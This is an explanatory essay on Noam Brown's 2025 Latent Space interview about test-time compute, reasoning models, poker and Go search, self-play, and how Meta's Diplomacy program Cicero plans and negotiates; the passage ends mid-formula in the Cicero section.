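# Noam Brown on Latent Space (2025): test-time compute and multi-agent AI

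## The episode and how Brown came to reasoning models

On 19 June 2025 the podcast Latent Space published *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a 77-minute interview with Noam Brown, a research scientist at OpenAI. The hosts were Alessio Fanelli, a partner at the venture capital firm Decibel, and swyx, the founder of SmolAI. They make the show for AI engineers, who build products using models that others have trained, and a good part of the conversation is about coding tools. The rest is about where progress in AI comes from. Brown argued that a model can become much stronger by thinking for longer before it answers, and that large numbers of AI systems working together might be more capable still.

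At the time of the episode, OpenAI's current reasoning model was o3. Brown told the hosts that he used it every day, that it had more or less replaced Google search for him, and that he was surprised how many people didn't know it existed. He also led OpenAI's multi-agent team, which works on AI systems that cooperate and compete with one another.

Brown came to reasoning models through building programs that play games. He began a PhD in 2012 at Carnegie Mellon University, where he worked on poker. He and Professor Tuomas Sandholm made Libratus, which beat leading professionals at two-player poker in 2017, and a six-player successor, Pluribus, followed in 2019. At FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, he worked on Cicero, a program that negotiates with human players in the board game Diplomacy. (He studied Diplomacy partly so he could debug Cicero, and won the game's world championship in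 2025.) He moved to OpenAI in 2023 and helped create o1, the company's first reasoning model.

### Some terms

In pre-training, the first stage of building a language model, the model processes an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, and its internal numbers, called parameters, are adjusted to make it better at predicting the next piece of text. For years, the main way to get a better model was to pre-train with more parameters, text and computation. In his TED talk *AI Won't Plateau* (2024), Brown put the cost of training GPT-2 in 2019 at about $5,000 and that of the largest models five years later at hundreds of millions of dollars, though asking one of those larger models a question still cost a fraction of a penny.

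In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task and receives a score, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. This requires a way to score attempts, but nobody has to supply a worked solution. A reasoning model is a language model trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before it answers. The working it writes out is its chain of thought. Ilge Akkaya, who worked on o1 with Brown, compared the chain of thought in Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* to the pencil-and-paper steps between an integral and its answer.

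Test-time compute, or inference compute, is the computation a trained model uses to answer a question. Using more of it helps with only some questions. In the same interview, Brown gave the examples of a Sudoku puzzle, which anyone with enough time can solve by trying possibilities, and the capital of Bhutan, which a person who doesn't know it couldn't work out even in two years of thinking.

The hosts and Brown also refer several times to the "bitter lesson", the title of a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that use more computation end up beating methods built on human knowledge of a particular problem. He named search and learning as two methods that seem to keep improving as computation grows. Brown discussed the essay in a lecture for Stanford's CS25 course, after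 Cicero and before o1. He thought the field had done very well at making learning general but had no general form of search, a gap he cared about because of his experience with poker.

### Claudico and Libratus

In April and May 2015, Claudico, a Carnegie Mellon program Brown had built with Sandholm and Sam Ganzfried, played 80,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four of the best human specialists. It lost by about 9.1 big blinds per 100 hands. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand.

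Brown later described this as a loss by a wide margin, obvious from the first day. The evidence at the time was less clear. Ganzfried (2015), in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em Competition*, called it a "relatively decisive" win for the humans, though it was statistically significant at the 90% level and not at 95%. The university's press release, *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015), called it a statistical tie.

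Brown was struck by how differently the two sides used their time. By his account, Claudico had played almost a trillion hands against itself over about three months on thousands of processors, while the professionals might have played ten million each in their lives. During the match, the program took about ten milliseconds over every decision, however hard, because it was only looking up an answer it had computed beforehand. The professionals would stop for seconds or minutes over difficult decisions.

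This contrast is slightly oversimplified. Ganzfried reports that Claudico did recompute its strategy during play in the last of the four betting rounds. But he adds that Doug Polk, one of the professionals, thought this was the strongest part of Claudico's game, which supports Brown's conclusion.

Searching during play means working out a strategy for the situation that has actually come up, instead of relying on one prepared for the whole game in advance. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (2018), explain how Libratus did it:

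1. Before the match, Libratus computed a rough strategy for the whole game, which they call the blueprint. The full game has about 10^161 decision points, far too many to visit even once. The program therefore lumped similar hands and bet sizes together and played this smaller game against itself, shifting towards the actions that it would have done better to choose earlier.
2. In the first two betting rounds of a real hand it mostly followed the blueprint, which is detailed there.
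3. On reaching the third round, or sooner if little enough of the game remained, it built a much finer model of the rest of that one hand and stopped lumping cards together.
4. It then solved the finer model under a constraint. The blueprint gives an estimate of what each possible opposing hand is worth at this point. The solver lets an imagined opponent either take that amount and leave or play on against the new strategy. If the new strategy had a hole in it, the imagined opponent would play on and collect more. The solver looks for a strategy that prevents this whichever cards the opponent holds.
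5. When the real opponent bet an amount that was missing from the model, Libratus added the bet and solved again.

The fourth step is needed because part of a poker hand cannot be solved in isolation. How often to bluff with weak cards depends on what the player would have done with strong ones, including in situations that never arose. Earlier programs, including Claudico, got around this by assuming that the opponent had so far followed the program's own precomputed strategy, but a real opponent can play differently. Extra computation during play was therefore not enough without a sound search procedure. In one of Brown and Sandholm's small test games, search with this assumption made the program nearly ten times easier to exploit than it was without search, while the constrained version made it about four times harder.

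The fifth step dealt with a weakness that had lost Claudico pots. Claudico rounded unfamiliar bets to the nearest familiar size, so its count of the money at stake could be wrong. In one hand it folded a reasonable holding after committing close to half its chips, because it had calculated its contribution as about 7,000 when the true figure was near 10,000.

In January 2017, Libratus played four professionals, two of whom, Dong Kim and Jason Les, had also played Claudico. Over 120,000 hands, it won by an average of 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, with a statistical significance of 99.98%. It also beat each of the four individually.

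Search was one of several changes between the two matches. Libratus also had an improved blueprint and a routine that worked overnight to fill the gaps its opponents had been probing. A better test of search is a comparison Brown and Sandholm ran between versions of Libratus, using their earlier champion program, Baby Tartanian8, as the opponent. The blueprint alone lost by 0.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with a margin of error of 1.5, so the two programs were about level. With search as used in the competition, Libratus won by 6.3, with a margin of error of 2.8. That seems to measure something close to the effect Brown had in mind, though only against another machine.

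### How much was thinking worth?

Brown often describes the benefit of search by how much larger a program without it would have to be to perform as well. The comparison comes from a graph from his PhD, which he described in the Stanford lecture. One axis shows a poker bot's size, measured by the number of groups into which it sorts situations, which is roughly comparable to a model's parameter count. The other shows how much the bot would lose to a perfect adversary. Brown had spent the first years of his PhD making his bots 100 times larger and had been proud of it. That increase cut the loss by about half, while adding search cut it about sevenfold. He extended the line for bots without search and estimated that one would have to be about 100,000 times larger to match the bot with search.

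The 100,000-fold figure is a long extrapolation, since nobody built a bot that much larger. Calculating from the rounded numbers in the lecture gives a figure nearer 400,000, which shows how much the answer depends on the slope of the line. According to *RL for LLMs*, Brown's slides for a later Stanford course, the graph also comes from a "medium-sized" poker game, not the full game that Libratus played.

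Brown made a similar estimate for Go. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero had a rating of around 5,200 with search and around 3,000 without it, and he put the threshold for superhuman play at about 3,600. By his rule of thumb, each doubling of model size and training adds about 120 points, so reaching 5,200 without search would again require scaling them up by a factor of roughly 100,000.

On the podcast, Brown gave a range of 1,000 to 100,000 times for poker, Diplomacy and Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards but their own. Latent Space's show notes list the range as 1,000 to 10,000. The transcript is the better source, and a stray "10,000 times" just before Brown gives his range may be the source of the notes' figure. The notes also make a more misleading error by presenting the ratio as an established fact about reasoning models. Brown was talking about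 games, and he immediately added that language models were not showing the effect because they responded instantly. He gave no equivalent figure for language models, and in the TED talk he said explicitly that the game results were all "in the domain of games".

Poker researchers had mostly left search alone, which is odd given how large the effect was. In the Stanford lecture, Brown attributed this partly to culture, since the field had grown out of game theory and reinforcement learning rather than chess programming. Search also made experiments slower and more expensive, and the annual competition between poker programs limited the computation they could use during play. The main reason, he thought, was that people underestimated the benefit of search, guessing that it might be a factor of ten. By early 2023 he saw language models in much the same position. While still at FAIR, he said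 on the podcast of the AI company Imbue (2023) that researchers were scaling up training while "the inference cost is still fixed".

### From a meal with Sutskever to o1

Brown had held a version of this view since at least late 2021, when he had a meal with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist. Sutskever asked when he expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. Brown answered that it was probably a long way off. He thought that language models were general but had no general way to reason, and he expected pre-training to become unaffordable before it produced superintelligence. Sutskever agreed that something more was necessary, but said that maybe it was not that hard to find. Brown expected finding it to take a long time, and said on the podcast that he had been wrong.

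Brown had not known that Sutskever and others at OpenAI were already trying reinforcement learning on the problem. The host swyx said the project was rumoured to be called "GPT-Zero", which Brown did not confirm, and asked why it had failed. Brown disputed that it had failed. He said that the early work had not produced a reasoning model but the later work built on it, and that experiments became easier as the underlying models got better and faster.

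There was still no obvious way to apply search outside games. The method that worked for Go did not work for poker, and neither was useful for writing an essay. In the Stanford lecture, Brown had broadened "search" to mean any way of using extra computation at decision time to make a better decision, and admitted that nobody yet knew how to do this in general. By that definition, both o1 and Libratus use search. Their mechanisms have little in common, though, and o1's chain of thought has nothing like the guarantee that Libratus got from its fourth step.

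Brown and his colleagues told Sequoia Capital that they had wanted a model that could detect its own mistakes and try another approach, and had discussed at length how to build that in. As a baseline, they tried having the model think for longer, and the behaviour appeared without anyone designing it. Hunter Lightman, who had spent most of his time at OpenAI on mathematics, recalled a model that scored higher on mathematics tests than any of the specialised systems they had made. When it got stuck, it would write that something was wrong and step back. Lightman also remembered Brown repeatedly asking why they didn't let the model think for longer, and said the results improved when they did.

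Brown dates the "very conclusive signs of life" to October or November 2023. The timing fits a Reuters story from that November, relayed by Fortune (2023). Two anonymous sources told Reuters that a secret OpenAI project called Q* had solved grade-school mathematics and that staff had warned the board about it in a letter. Brown did not mention Q* on the podcast, so the connection is a guess.

After these results, people at OpenAI still disagreed about the purpose of the research and the resources it should get. Many of those working on reasoning and reinforcement learning saw it as a way to get more out of limited data, since they expected to run out of useful text before they ran out of computing power. Brown agreed, but thought it was also equivalent to a very large increase in computation. OpenAI was smaller in 2023 and short of computing power, so any resources for reasoning had to come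 from other projects. Some staff doubted that the gains would extend to other kinds of task, or thought the company was concentrating on them too much. Brown credits OpenAI's leadership with investing heavily anyway. He is not a neutral judge, since he was on the side that prevailed, but he says the choice was far less obvious then than it seems in retrospect.

OpenAI released the first version, o1-preview, in September 2024. Brown said on the podcast that a colleague had left for a competing lab before the announcement, believing that OpenAI was overrating the idea. After the release, this person saw their new co-workers become alarmed and shift their research towards reasoning. Brown did not name the person or the lab, but DeepSeek, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all released reasoning models in the following months.

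## Thinking time as a way to make models stronger

People often explain reasoning models with an analogy from psychology, made famous by Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. System 1 is fast, intuitive judgement and System 2 is slow, deliberate thought. A model that answers at once uses something like System 1, and a reasoning model adds something like System 2. On the podcast, swyx asked Brown where the analogy fails. Brown said the two systems aren't independent, because a model has to be fairly capable already before extra thinking helps much. He thought GPT-2 would have gained almost nothing from being a reasoning model. He then partly defended the analogy by pointing out that animals have the same limit, since a pigeon could think about chess for a thousand years without getting any better at it.

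### How capable does a model have to be?

Brown admitted that he hadn't measured the threshold. He was relying on the experience of researchers who had asked very small models to write out their steps and seen little benefit. Later work mostly agrees with him. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) covers 14 models and reports that extended reasoning helps only on problems of middling difficulty. Models got easy problems right without it, and it made no difference on problems too far beyond them. So the threshold depends on the task as well as the model. *Exstill* (2026) cites a similar result, that a small model that uses its thinking time well can beat one fourteen times its size on problems the small model can already partly solve.

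A result in *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) is awkward for Brown, though. A network with only 5 million parameters, a few hundred times fewer than GPT-2, solved 87% of a large set of very hard Sudokus after training on about 1,000 examples. The network keeps a draft answer and a scratchpad of numbers. It updates the scratchpad several times, revises the draft, and repeats the cycle. Training scores the draft after each of up to 16 rounds of this, so the network learns to improve whatever draft it has. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) lists later versions that reach 97% to 99.9%.

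These networks can only solve the kind of puzzle they trained on, so they don't refute Brown's claim about language models. But they suggest that the threshold depends on whether another step of thinking tends to improve the answer, rather than on the model's size. A language model gets the ability to improve its answers this way from broad pre-training, while a tiny network can learn it for Sudoku alone.

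Models can also need less thinking for the same task as they improve. Brown's example was tic-tac-toe. GPT-4.5, a large OpenAI model without reasoning, made legal moves and played decently but sometimes made mistakes, so perfect play still needed System 2. He thought a future GPT-6 might play perfectly with System 1 alone. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) gives a similar theoretical result, that the best chain of thought gets shorter as a model captures more of a task's structure internally.

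### Which questions benefit?

Brown thought that models clearly benefit from thinking when they play GeoGuessr, a game in which players work out where a photograph was taken. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 and Google's Gemini rival human experts at guessing the location but lag behind them in giving reasons that a person could check. This finding is consistent with Brown's claim but can't show how much of the models' skill comes from thinking.

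Brown's example at the other extreme was recalling a person's date of birth without web access, which is the same kind of question as naming the capital of Bhutan. "You either know it or you don't," he said.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 reasoning models on this kind of question. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) with almost no change in accuracy. As GPT-5 mini's reasoning grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens, its rate of wrong answers on one test rose by over 15 percentage points. For a third model, 95% of the new errors on that test were on questions it had previously declined to answer. In one case, that model started with "maybe in 2005", made up supporting details, and ended up fairly sure of a wrong date. The paper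 also gives a mathematical version of Brown's argument that more computation can't add information about an arbitrary fact that the model doesn't contain.

But a model can store a fact and still fail to recall it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it in its original context, then asked for it in other ways, including in reverse. The best models had stored 95–98% of the facts but couldn't recall 25–33% of them without thinking. Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but couldn't recall directly.

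In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) looked into why. They replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on one set of questions was still 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without reasoning, so part of the benefit comes from the extra computation alone. More of it comes from recalling related facts, which make the right answer easier to reach. The benefit of the filler peaked at around 2,000 tokens and then declined.

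Brown's more recent version of the claim accounts for this. On No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), he said that a model asked when Abraham Lincoln was born does better with a little time to think, but gains nothing more from a week. He contrasted this with his old example of Sudoku, which any model should eventually solve by trial and error.

That is true in principle, but "eventually" could be a very long time. A puzzle with 25 numbers filled in leaves 56 blanks, and there are about 10^53 ways to fill them. A practical solver needs good guesses as well as a fast check, so it still needs System 1. More thinking can also make answers worse. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found that accuracy rose and then fell when models were kept going by adding the word "Wait" to their reasoning. Because this method forces a model to continue, the result is weaker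 evidence about models that choose when to stop.

### Tasks that are hard to check

Sudoku is a verifiable task, meaning there is an easy, objective way to check an answer. Arithmetic and coding problems that come with tests are also verifiable. Because reinforcement learning depends on scoring attempts, many researchers suspected that reasoning models would excel in mathematics and coding and not much else.

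Brown was surprised by how common this view was. His counterexample was Deep Research, an OpenAI product that searches the web and writes a report. A report can't be tested as right or wrong the way a program can, but people were using Deep Research and liked the results. Brown called this "an existence proof". He argued that people can tell a good report from a mediocre one, and that this judgement, even if partly subjective, is enough of a signal for improvement.

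I think this supports the claim that reasoning models can be useful on such tasks. It doesn't show whether they keep getting better as they think for longer.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has the best evidence on that. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far larger budgets than usual on five benchmarks. The models could submit answers repeatedly, and software summarised their earlier work when it grew too long. Each model attempted every task ten times, and in half of those runs it was told whether each submission was right. The table gives the average gain from raising the budget beyond the top of its usual range.

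| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
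| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The coding gains are small partly because the comparison starts from the usual budgets for those two tests, which are already large. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from a starting point of 1 million tokens to 10 million improved coding performance by about 25%. The mathematics result comes from only twelve problems. HealthBench is the real exception, since its scores hardly moved even though its budget rose more than 600-fold.

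HealthBench is also the hardest of the five to check. Doctors wrote the marking criteria, and a language model applied them. But the same computation did help when McFadyen and colleagues divided it among ten separate attempts. The share of tasks with at least one good answer rose from 50% to 78%, though someone has to pick out the good answer. When the researchers counted only a model's first or last submission in a further analysis, HealthBench results fell more than any others, because models would find a good answer and then replace it with a worse one.

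This suggests the models could produce better medical answers but couldn't reliably recognise them. Feedback also mattered on Humanity's Last Exam, where scores rose by 15.5 points when models were told whether their answers were right and by 8.3 when they weren't. The HealthBench result limits Brown's claim but doesn't overturn it, because it comes from a single test in which a fairly weak model graded the answers and, unlike Deep Research, the models tested had no tools for looking things up.

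### What a bigger budget buys

AISI's cybersecurity results show how large the effect can be when a model can check its own work. In these "capture the flag" tasks, the model breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. AISI summarises performance as an 80% time horizon, which is the length of task at which a model succeeds four times out of five. Task length is the time a skilled person would need.

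AISI estimates that this horizon is roughly 2 hours for current frontier models with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, and 14 hours with 50 million. A budget 20 times as large therefore makes the horizon 7 times as long. If the relationship is smooth between those two points, each doubling of the budget lengthens the horizon by a bit under 60%.

The token budget also affects how fast models appear to be improving. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models gain mostly by solving harder problems and solving them more consistently. This is roughly what one would expect from Brown's threshold.

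### The two ceilings: cost and time

The hosts asked Brown what the cause would be if progress from test-time compute stalled by 2030. He imagined models' thinking time growing from three minutes to three hours, three days and then three weeks, and named two problems.

One barrier to longer thinking is cost. Three weeks is about 10,000 times as long as three minutes, so if cost rises in proportion, an answer that costs $1 becomes one that costs $10,000. Brown called this a soft barrier, like the rising cost of pre-training, and said that people underrate how much more efficiently models now think. On some questions o3 thought for longer than o1-preview, but not radically longer, and it was far better. The AISI study partly supports him. On four of six benchmarks, newer models used fewer tokens on the tasks they could solve, but there was no clear reduction on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last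 Exam.

The other problem is wall-clock time, the time a researcher waits for an experiment to finish. If each experiment takes three hours, a lab can run about 2,900 of them one after another in a year. If each takes three weeks, it can run about 17. Brown accepted that labs can run some experiments in parallel, but often the result of one determines what to try next. He called this "the strongest case for long timelines", meaning the best reason to think very advanced AI is still far off. The delay would matter most in fields such as drug discovery, where finding out whether a drug extends life takes years however fast the computer is.

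On No Priors, he used the same argument against an overnight intelligence explosion, in which a model learns to make itself smarter and each improvement immediately leads to the next. If models do their best work only after running for a long time, each improvement has to wait for the previous long run to finish.

There are two replies to this. Running 50 experiments at once gives a lab 850 results a year instead of 17. It still gets only 17 chances to learn from one batch before planning the next, but it can choose from many more ideas each time. Making the thinking faster helps more directly. If better chips and more efficient models cut three weeks to three days, the lab gets about 120 rounds a year. This is plausible because Brown thinks a new model can cut the cost of reaching a given mathematical result by a factor of 10 or 100, and lower cost often, though not always, means less waiting.

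The time ceiling is a good argument against an intelligence explosion that takes one night, but a much weaker one against an explosion that takes a year or two. Brown doesn't rule out something like the slower version. He expects a gradual takeoff as the remaining bottlenecks shrink.

### Scaffolds and routers

Brown told the engineers in the audience that he expected the scaffolds and routers many of them were building to be "washed away by scale". Scaffolds, also called harnesses, are software around a model that organises its calls, tools and memory. Routers decide which model a request should go to or how much thinking it should get.

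Brown had already seen engineers build elaborate systems that called GPT-4o many times to imitate reasoning, only for o1 to do the job with a single query, often better. "The ideal harness is no harness," he said. When people began testing models on Pokémon games, he wanted o3 to play with no harness, even though it didn't get far. OpenAI also wanted a single unified model that wouldn't need a router. He didn't object to developers using harnesses and routers if they helped now, but warned them not to spend six months on something that might be obsolete in six months.

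Less than two months later, in August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 with a router. According to *Exstill*, it sends each request to either a fast model or a deeper reasoning model, depending on the request's complexity and the tools it needs. This doesn't prove Brown wrong, since he had said "eventually", but his own company evidently still found a router useful. Other products have moved closer to what he described. Gemini 2.5 is one model with an adjustable thinking budget, and OpenAI now sells its reasoning models with an effort setting that runs from none to max. A model with such a setting may not need a separate router, but somebody still has to decide how much thinking to use for each question.

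Scaffolds have remained useful for longer than Brown's remarks suggested. In his 2026 Stanford slides, Brown wrote that o1 worked for seconds, o3 for minutes and OpenAI's model for the International Mathematical Olympiad for hours, while "today, scaffolds operate over days/weeks". As an example, he said on No Priors that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Other people then got GPT-5.5, a public model, to produce the disproof by having it list possible approaches and explore the promising ones. Brown guessed that a general-purpose scaffold could have done this automatically for between $1,000 and $100,000.

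The forecast therefore looks only partly right so far. Each new model makes some scaffolds unnecessary, but people build others to push that model further. The scaffold in the Erdős example is very simple and not specific to geometry, so it is easier to reconcile with the bitter lesson than a harness built for one game.

Brown now asks whether a scaffold or router beats letting one model think for longer with the same amount of computation. He said a consensus among several models will usually beat any one of them, but it also uses more computation. The AISI study has some evidence for his side. Dividing a fixed budget among ten attempts helped newer models less than older ones, and on FrontierMath three of the newest did slightly better with one long run.

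### Stating the budget

Brown based a 2026 essay on that demand for equal budgets. He wrote it after OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which looked only a few percentage points better than GPT-5.4 on the usual grid of benchmark scores. According to Brown, the grid didn't show that GPT-5.4 had thought for much longer at its highest setting, and with equal thinking time, GPT-5.5 was substantially better. Brown works for OpenAI, so he has an interest in that conclusion, but AISI, which does not, reached the same view about how to report results.

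Brown says that letting a model run until its score stops rising worked for GPT-3, which soon ran out of useful things to do, but that current models can keep improving for weeks on some benchmarks. He recommends either fixing a budget in advance or plotting the score against tokens, cost or time. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, cites his criticism and agrees that a score at one fixed level of spending is less informative when scores are still rising at that level.

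The same problem affects safety testing. Before releasing a model, AI companies test whether it could help someone cause serious harm, such as by making a biological weapon. Brown argues in the slides that these tests usually cost less than $100 to run, while a determined state could spend $10 million, more than 100,000 times as much. A model might pass at the lower budget and be dangerous at the higher one. In the abstract for *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, Brown calls for companies to update their safety frameworks to account for realistic high-compute use. In practice, that means stating the budget behind each result and projecting what the model could do with a larger one.

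The only sure way to learn what a model can do in a month is to run it for a month. That may take too long, since Brown says OpenAI releases a new model every two or three months. He thinks evaluators could instead estimate the answer from the slope of the results at smaller budgets. Many of AISI's curves rise smoothly, which gives this idea some support.

A smooth average can hide sudden changes on individual tasks, though. One of AISI's tests is a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with less than 30 million tokens. About 8% of the shorter cyber tasks went unsolved until the budget reached at least 10 million. An evaluator who stopped at 5 million would have seen every attempt at these tasks fail. AISI is working on ways to forecast such results from runs that use fewer tokens, but still considers it an open question whether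 this is possible.

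## Why self-play worked in poker and Go but not in Diplomacy

DeepMind's Go programs became superhuman in roughly three steps, and language models have now taken the first two. AlphaGo first learned from human games, much as a language model learns from internet text. It then searched ahead before each move, which Brown compares to a reasoning model's thinking. The third step was self-play, in which a system improves by playing against copies of itself. This took the Go programs from about human level to play that Brown calls incomprehensible to humans. He told Latent Space that many people expect self-play to do the same for language models, and that they may see it as the last step to superintelligence. He expects it to be much harder this time, because self-play often lacks the clear target it has in Go.

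### Minimax and exploitative play

In a zero-sum game, whatever one side wins the other loses. A minimax strategy, which poker players call game theory optimal, gives the best result a player can guarantee against any opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, it means choosing each option at random a third of the time, which makes the average result zero whatever the opponent does.

Suppose a win scores 1, a loss scores -1, and the opponent plays paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each. A player who always chooses scissors wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average score of 0.25 per round. Random play still averages 0. Always choosing scissors is an exploitative strategy because it departs from minimax play to take advantage of a particular opponent's mistakes. But if the opponent notices and switches to rock, the exploiter loses every round.

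Minimax play does better in poker than in rock-paper-scissors. In rock-paper-scissors, every choice does equally well against a random player, so the random player can't expect to profit. In poker, many choices lose money against a minimax strategy, and opponents find it hard to tell which, so Libratus could beat professionals without tailoring its play to each of them. But against a weak player who folds to every bluff, a human expert would bluff constantly and win more than Libratus.

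Brown attributed the lack of good exploitative bots to the amount of data they need. He estimated that a person can read an opponent's strengths and weaknesses within a dozen hands, while bots in the mid-2010s needed about 10,000. These figures are rough recollections. He added that newer methods need fewer hands.

Brown sees a similar weakness in language models, which need more data than people do to reach the same performance. The comparison is loose because it is unclear how many tokens' worth of experience a baby absorbs. He thinks data efficiency is probably among the most important unsolved research questions. Better algorithms might help, and so might data from outside the internet, since people don't learn only by reading.

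### What self-play guarantees

In two-player zero-sum games, Brown said, copies of an AI that learn from playing each other will converge to the minimax strategy, "guaranteed". This holds for suitable algorithms with enough computation and memory, but he didn't mention that it may be only the average of their play over time that converges. For example, suppose two copies play rock-paper-scissors and each learns to beat the other's last move. If both start with rock, both switch to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock, and they never settle. Their average over time is still the minimax strategy, which plays each move a third of the time.

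Regret matching, an algorithm Brown used in his Diplomacy research, has a guarantee of this kind. After each round, a player calculates how much better each action would have done than the strategy it was following. Each action's running total is its regret, and the player then chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) explains that the average strategy gets within a distance ε of equilibrium after a number of rounds that grows no faster than 1/ε². Halving the error may therefore take four times as many rounds. The guarantee doesn't cover the player's final strategy.

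A program can also be superhuman and still far from minimax play. Bakhtin and colleagues, including Brown, used self-play to train an agent, DORA, on a two-player version of Diplomacy. It scored 78% against top human players, after a correction for luck. They then trained another program purely to beat DORA, and it won 90.5% of its games against DORA.

### Self-play in mathematics

Brown's example of an unclear goal is a game in which one model sets mathematics problems and another solves them. If the setter wins whenever the solver fails, this is a two-player zero-sum game, and self-play may well converge on a good strategy for it. But the setter might settle on 30-digit multiplication, which is very hard for a language model and not a useful thing to get better at, so the problem is the goal of the game. The host swyx asked what the goal should be instead, and Brown said only that many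 people were thinking about it.

*Absolute Zero* (2025), released the month before the podcast, offers a partial answer. A single model proposes tasks and solves them, and an outside environment checks the results. The proposer is more like a teacher than an opponent, because its reward favours tasks that are challenging but learnable, and it gains little from a problem the solver can never do.

The reward handles impossible tasks better than dull ones, because a dull task, such as a multiplication problem of the right length, can also be challenging and learnable. The training stays useful partly because people chose the subject. According to *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025), the system trains on three families of coding tasks, and the environment turns each valid proposal into a problem with a known solution. *Search Self-play* (2025) applies the approach to agents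 that answer questions with a search engine. These methods make self-play practical where answers can be checked, but people still have to decide what is worth learning.

### Conventions in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is set in Europe just before the First World War. Seven players negotiate in private, then reveal their moves simultaneously, and no promise is binding. Units are evenly matched, so a player usually needs another player's support to take territory.

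Diplomacy is zero-sum, because players compete for shares of a fixed total score. But with seven players, two can gain at a third's expense if they coordinate. If France and Germany join against a neighbour, one must attack and the other must order support for exactly that attack. Either can lead the attack, but both must expect the same one to do so. Self-play can settle on conventions that work perfectly among copies of the same bot but fail with everyone else. Brown compared this to insisting on English at a table where everybody else is speaking French.

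Brown expected the poker approach to work when he started on Diplomacy. Bakhtin and colleagues tested it by training an agent called DORA from scratch, through self-play, on the seven-player game without messages. They then ran games with one copy of one agent and six copies of another. The other agents included SearchBot, an earlier program that learned from human games, and a "human-start" agent that learned from human games before improving through self-play. With seven players, an equal share of the score would be 14.3%.

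| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA, second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human-start agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-start agent | DORA | 3.2% |

The third and fourth rows are the best evidence for Brown's explanation. The two DORA agents were trained with the same method and different random seeds, yet each did badly among copies of the other. A difference in skill does not easily explain this. The fifth row suggests that self-play is still valuable once human data has supplied the conventions.

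A skilled program can sometimes do well despite unfamiliar conventions. DORA, which was trained through self-play, scored 22.8% against six copies of DipNet, a weaker program trained on human games. Self-play also worked for Pluribus in six-player poker, where the two-player guarantee doesn't apply either, perhaps because poker offers few chances to cooperate.

Adding conversation makes the problem worse. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) points out that agents trained from scratch in a cooperative game with free-form messages would almost certainly not end up using English.

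### How Cicero worked

Cicero, the program Brown worked on at Meta, combined self-play with human data. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe a planner that chooses moves and a language model that talks about them:

1. The team took a language model with 2.7 billion parameters and trained it on messages from about 40,000 human games. They labelled each message with the moves it implied for the sender and the recipient, so the model learned to write messages that fit a given pair of moves. They call these planned moves "intents".
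2. During a game, the planner uses the board and the conversations to predict what the other players will do, and picks a good response.
3. Cicero's own planned move forms one half of the intent. For the other half, it considers the moves the recipient is likely to make and picks the one that would help Cicero most.
4. The language model writes a message to match. Filters then remove nonsense, messages that contradict the plan, and messages that would hurt Cicero's position, such as one that warns a victim of an attack.
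5. Cicero plans again each time it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it plays its latest plan.

The planner uses an algorithm called piKL to stay close to human play. It assumes that each player wants to maximise

U(π) = u(π) − λ · KL(π‖τ)

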